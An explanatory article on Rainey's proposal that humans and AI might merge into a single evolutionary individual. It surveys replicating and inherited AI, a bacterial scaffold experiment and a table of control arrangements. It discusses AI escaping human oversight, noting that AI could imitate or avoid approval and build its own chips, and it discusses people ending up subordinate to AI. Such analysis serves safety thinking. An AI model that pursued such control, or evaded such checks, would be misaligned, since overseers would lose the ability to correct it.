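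- **Replicating AI.** AI systems copy themselves with variation and form their own lineages, which then enter lasting partnerships with people. This would require the partners' reproductive interests to align. Rainey expects conflicts like those between hosts and symbionts, and so a need for sanctions or partner choice.
- **Inherited AI.** Children receive AI systems that derive from their parents'. This requires a stable rule of transmission, and the human–AI pairs must differ in ways that affect how many descendants they leave.

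Rainey regards inherited AI as the clearest candidate for a transition. His earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), describes how a law might start one by requiring everyone to have an AI device and to have its contents copied to a device for each child. He calls such an outside rule a scaffold because it makes separate things reproduce together before they have evolved to do so.

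An experiment in the same paper used a scaffold to keep two bacterial strains together. Researchers filled 60 wells with equal mixtures of a red strain and a green strain, which differed only in the fluorescent protein they made. The green strain grew faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded 30 mixtures and started two new wells from each of the others. When they discarded mixtures at random, green had eliminated red in every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the most evenly balanced mixtures, both strains persisted.

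The slower, red strain survived because the researchers kept selecting for balance. Rainey expects continued selection to favour bacteria that interact in ways that preserve the balance, eventually making the outside rule unnecessary. A mathematical model supports this, but the experiment did not run long enough to show it. If people were in the red strain's position, their safety would depend for a long time on whoever enforced the law.

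Inherited AI would also pose the problem for humans that gut bacteria pose for their hosts. Selection would act on human–AI pairs only once per human generation, and in that time AI would go through many rounds of training and release. Developers' choices between those rounds would shape the AI far more than how many children its owners had. A family could refuse outside updates, but its AI would end up decades out of date. Nearly all transmission would therefore be horizontal, in the sense used earlier for symbionts. Useful AI might still spread well this way, but by attracting customers, so the protection would again depend on usefulness.

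Rainey thinks it would probably work best for a child to inherit an AI from only one parent, because inheriting mitochondria from both parents would cause harmful conflict between the two sets. But the bacterium *Wolbachia* can gain by killing sons because only mothers pass it on, and an AI that only mothers passed on would likewise lose nothing by neglecting sons. Rainey also worries that states, or cultural and religious groups, could alter what parents pass on to serve their own ends.

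Firms could make the transition sooner than families. They vary and compete, but a firm does not normally produce offspring that resemble it. Rainey suggests that this could change if a firm's routines, training and decisions were stored in an AI that others could copy to a new place, where it would recruit new staff. Market competition could then favour the firms whose copies spread best. Those firms would probably hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines, and the people would be the firm's most replaceable part.

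The table compares the proposals with the mutualism between aphids and *Buchnera*. The entries are judgements about how each proposal would work with current software.

| Arrangement | Joint reproduction | Few competing variants | No exit | No substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphid and *Buchnera* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in nearly all aphids |
| Human approval or feedback | No | No | Only where others demand approval | Until AI can imitate or avoid it |
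| Control of chips and data centres | No | No | Only while the controllers act together | Until AI can build its own |
| Brain implants | No | No | For the person, perhaps | AI has other users |
| Persistent AI | No | Possible, if one system dominates | For people, perhaps | Depends on what AI still needs from people |
| Replicating AI | Only if each lineage stays with one human lineage | No | No | AI could take other partners |
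| Inherited AI | Yes, while the law holds | Only without outside updates | Only while the law holds | AI does not need this family |

### Which part would be in command

Rainey warns that if one of the proposals worked and people and AI became a single individual, the human part might not control it. When the complex cell evolved, one microbe, an archaeon, gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will control the result, so having made AI would not protect people. Control goes to the part best placed to coordinate reproduction and information, and people could end up in what Rainey calls "an essential but subordinate role".

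Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) notes that Rainey's paper sets out how to recognise a transition and does not predict one. Rainey's warning is useful even if no transition happens, because it separates human survival from human control. Even a perfect shared fate would ensure only that AI could not survive without some humans, not that humans kept control.

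Hochberg is less worried. He told the institute that such a change would be neither unusual nor necessarily threatening, since many transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms of life. This is true of those forms of life as wholes, but it leaves out how their parts fared. For example, the mitochondria in men are never passed on to their children.

Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process towards cooperative integration and continued human agency. These goals may conflict, because Rainey says the parts have progressively lost autonomy in every known transition of this kind. Mohseni similarly objects to domestication as a model, because a stronger partner that controls the weaker one's reproduction may sustain it for a very long time,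 but on the stronger partner's terms.
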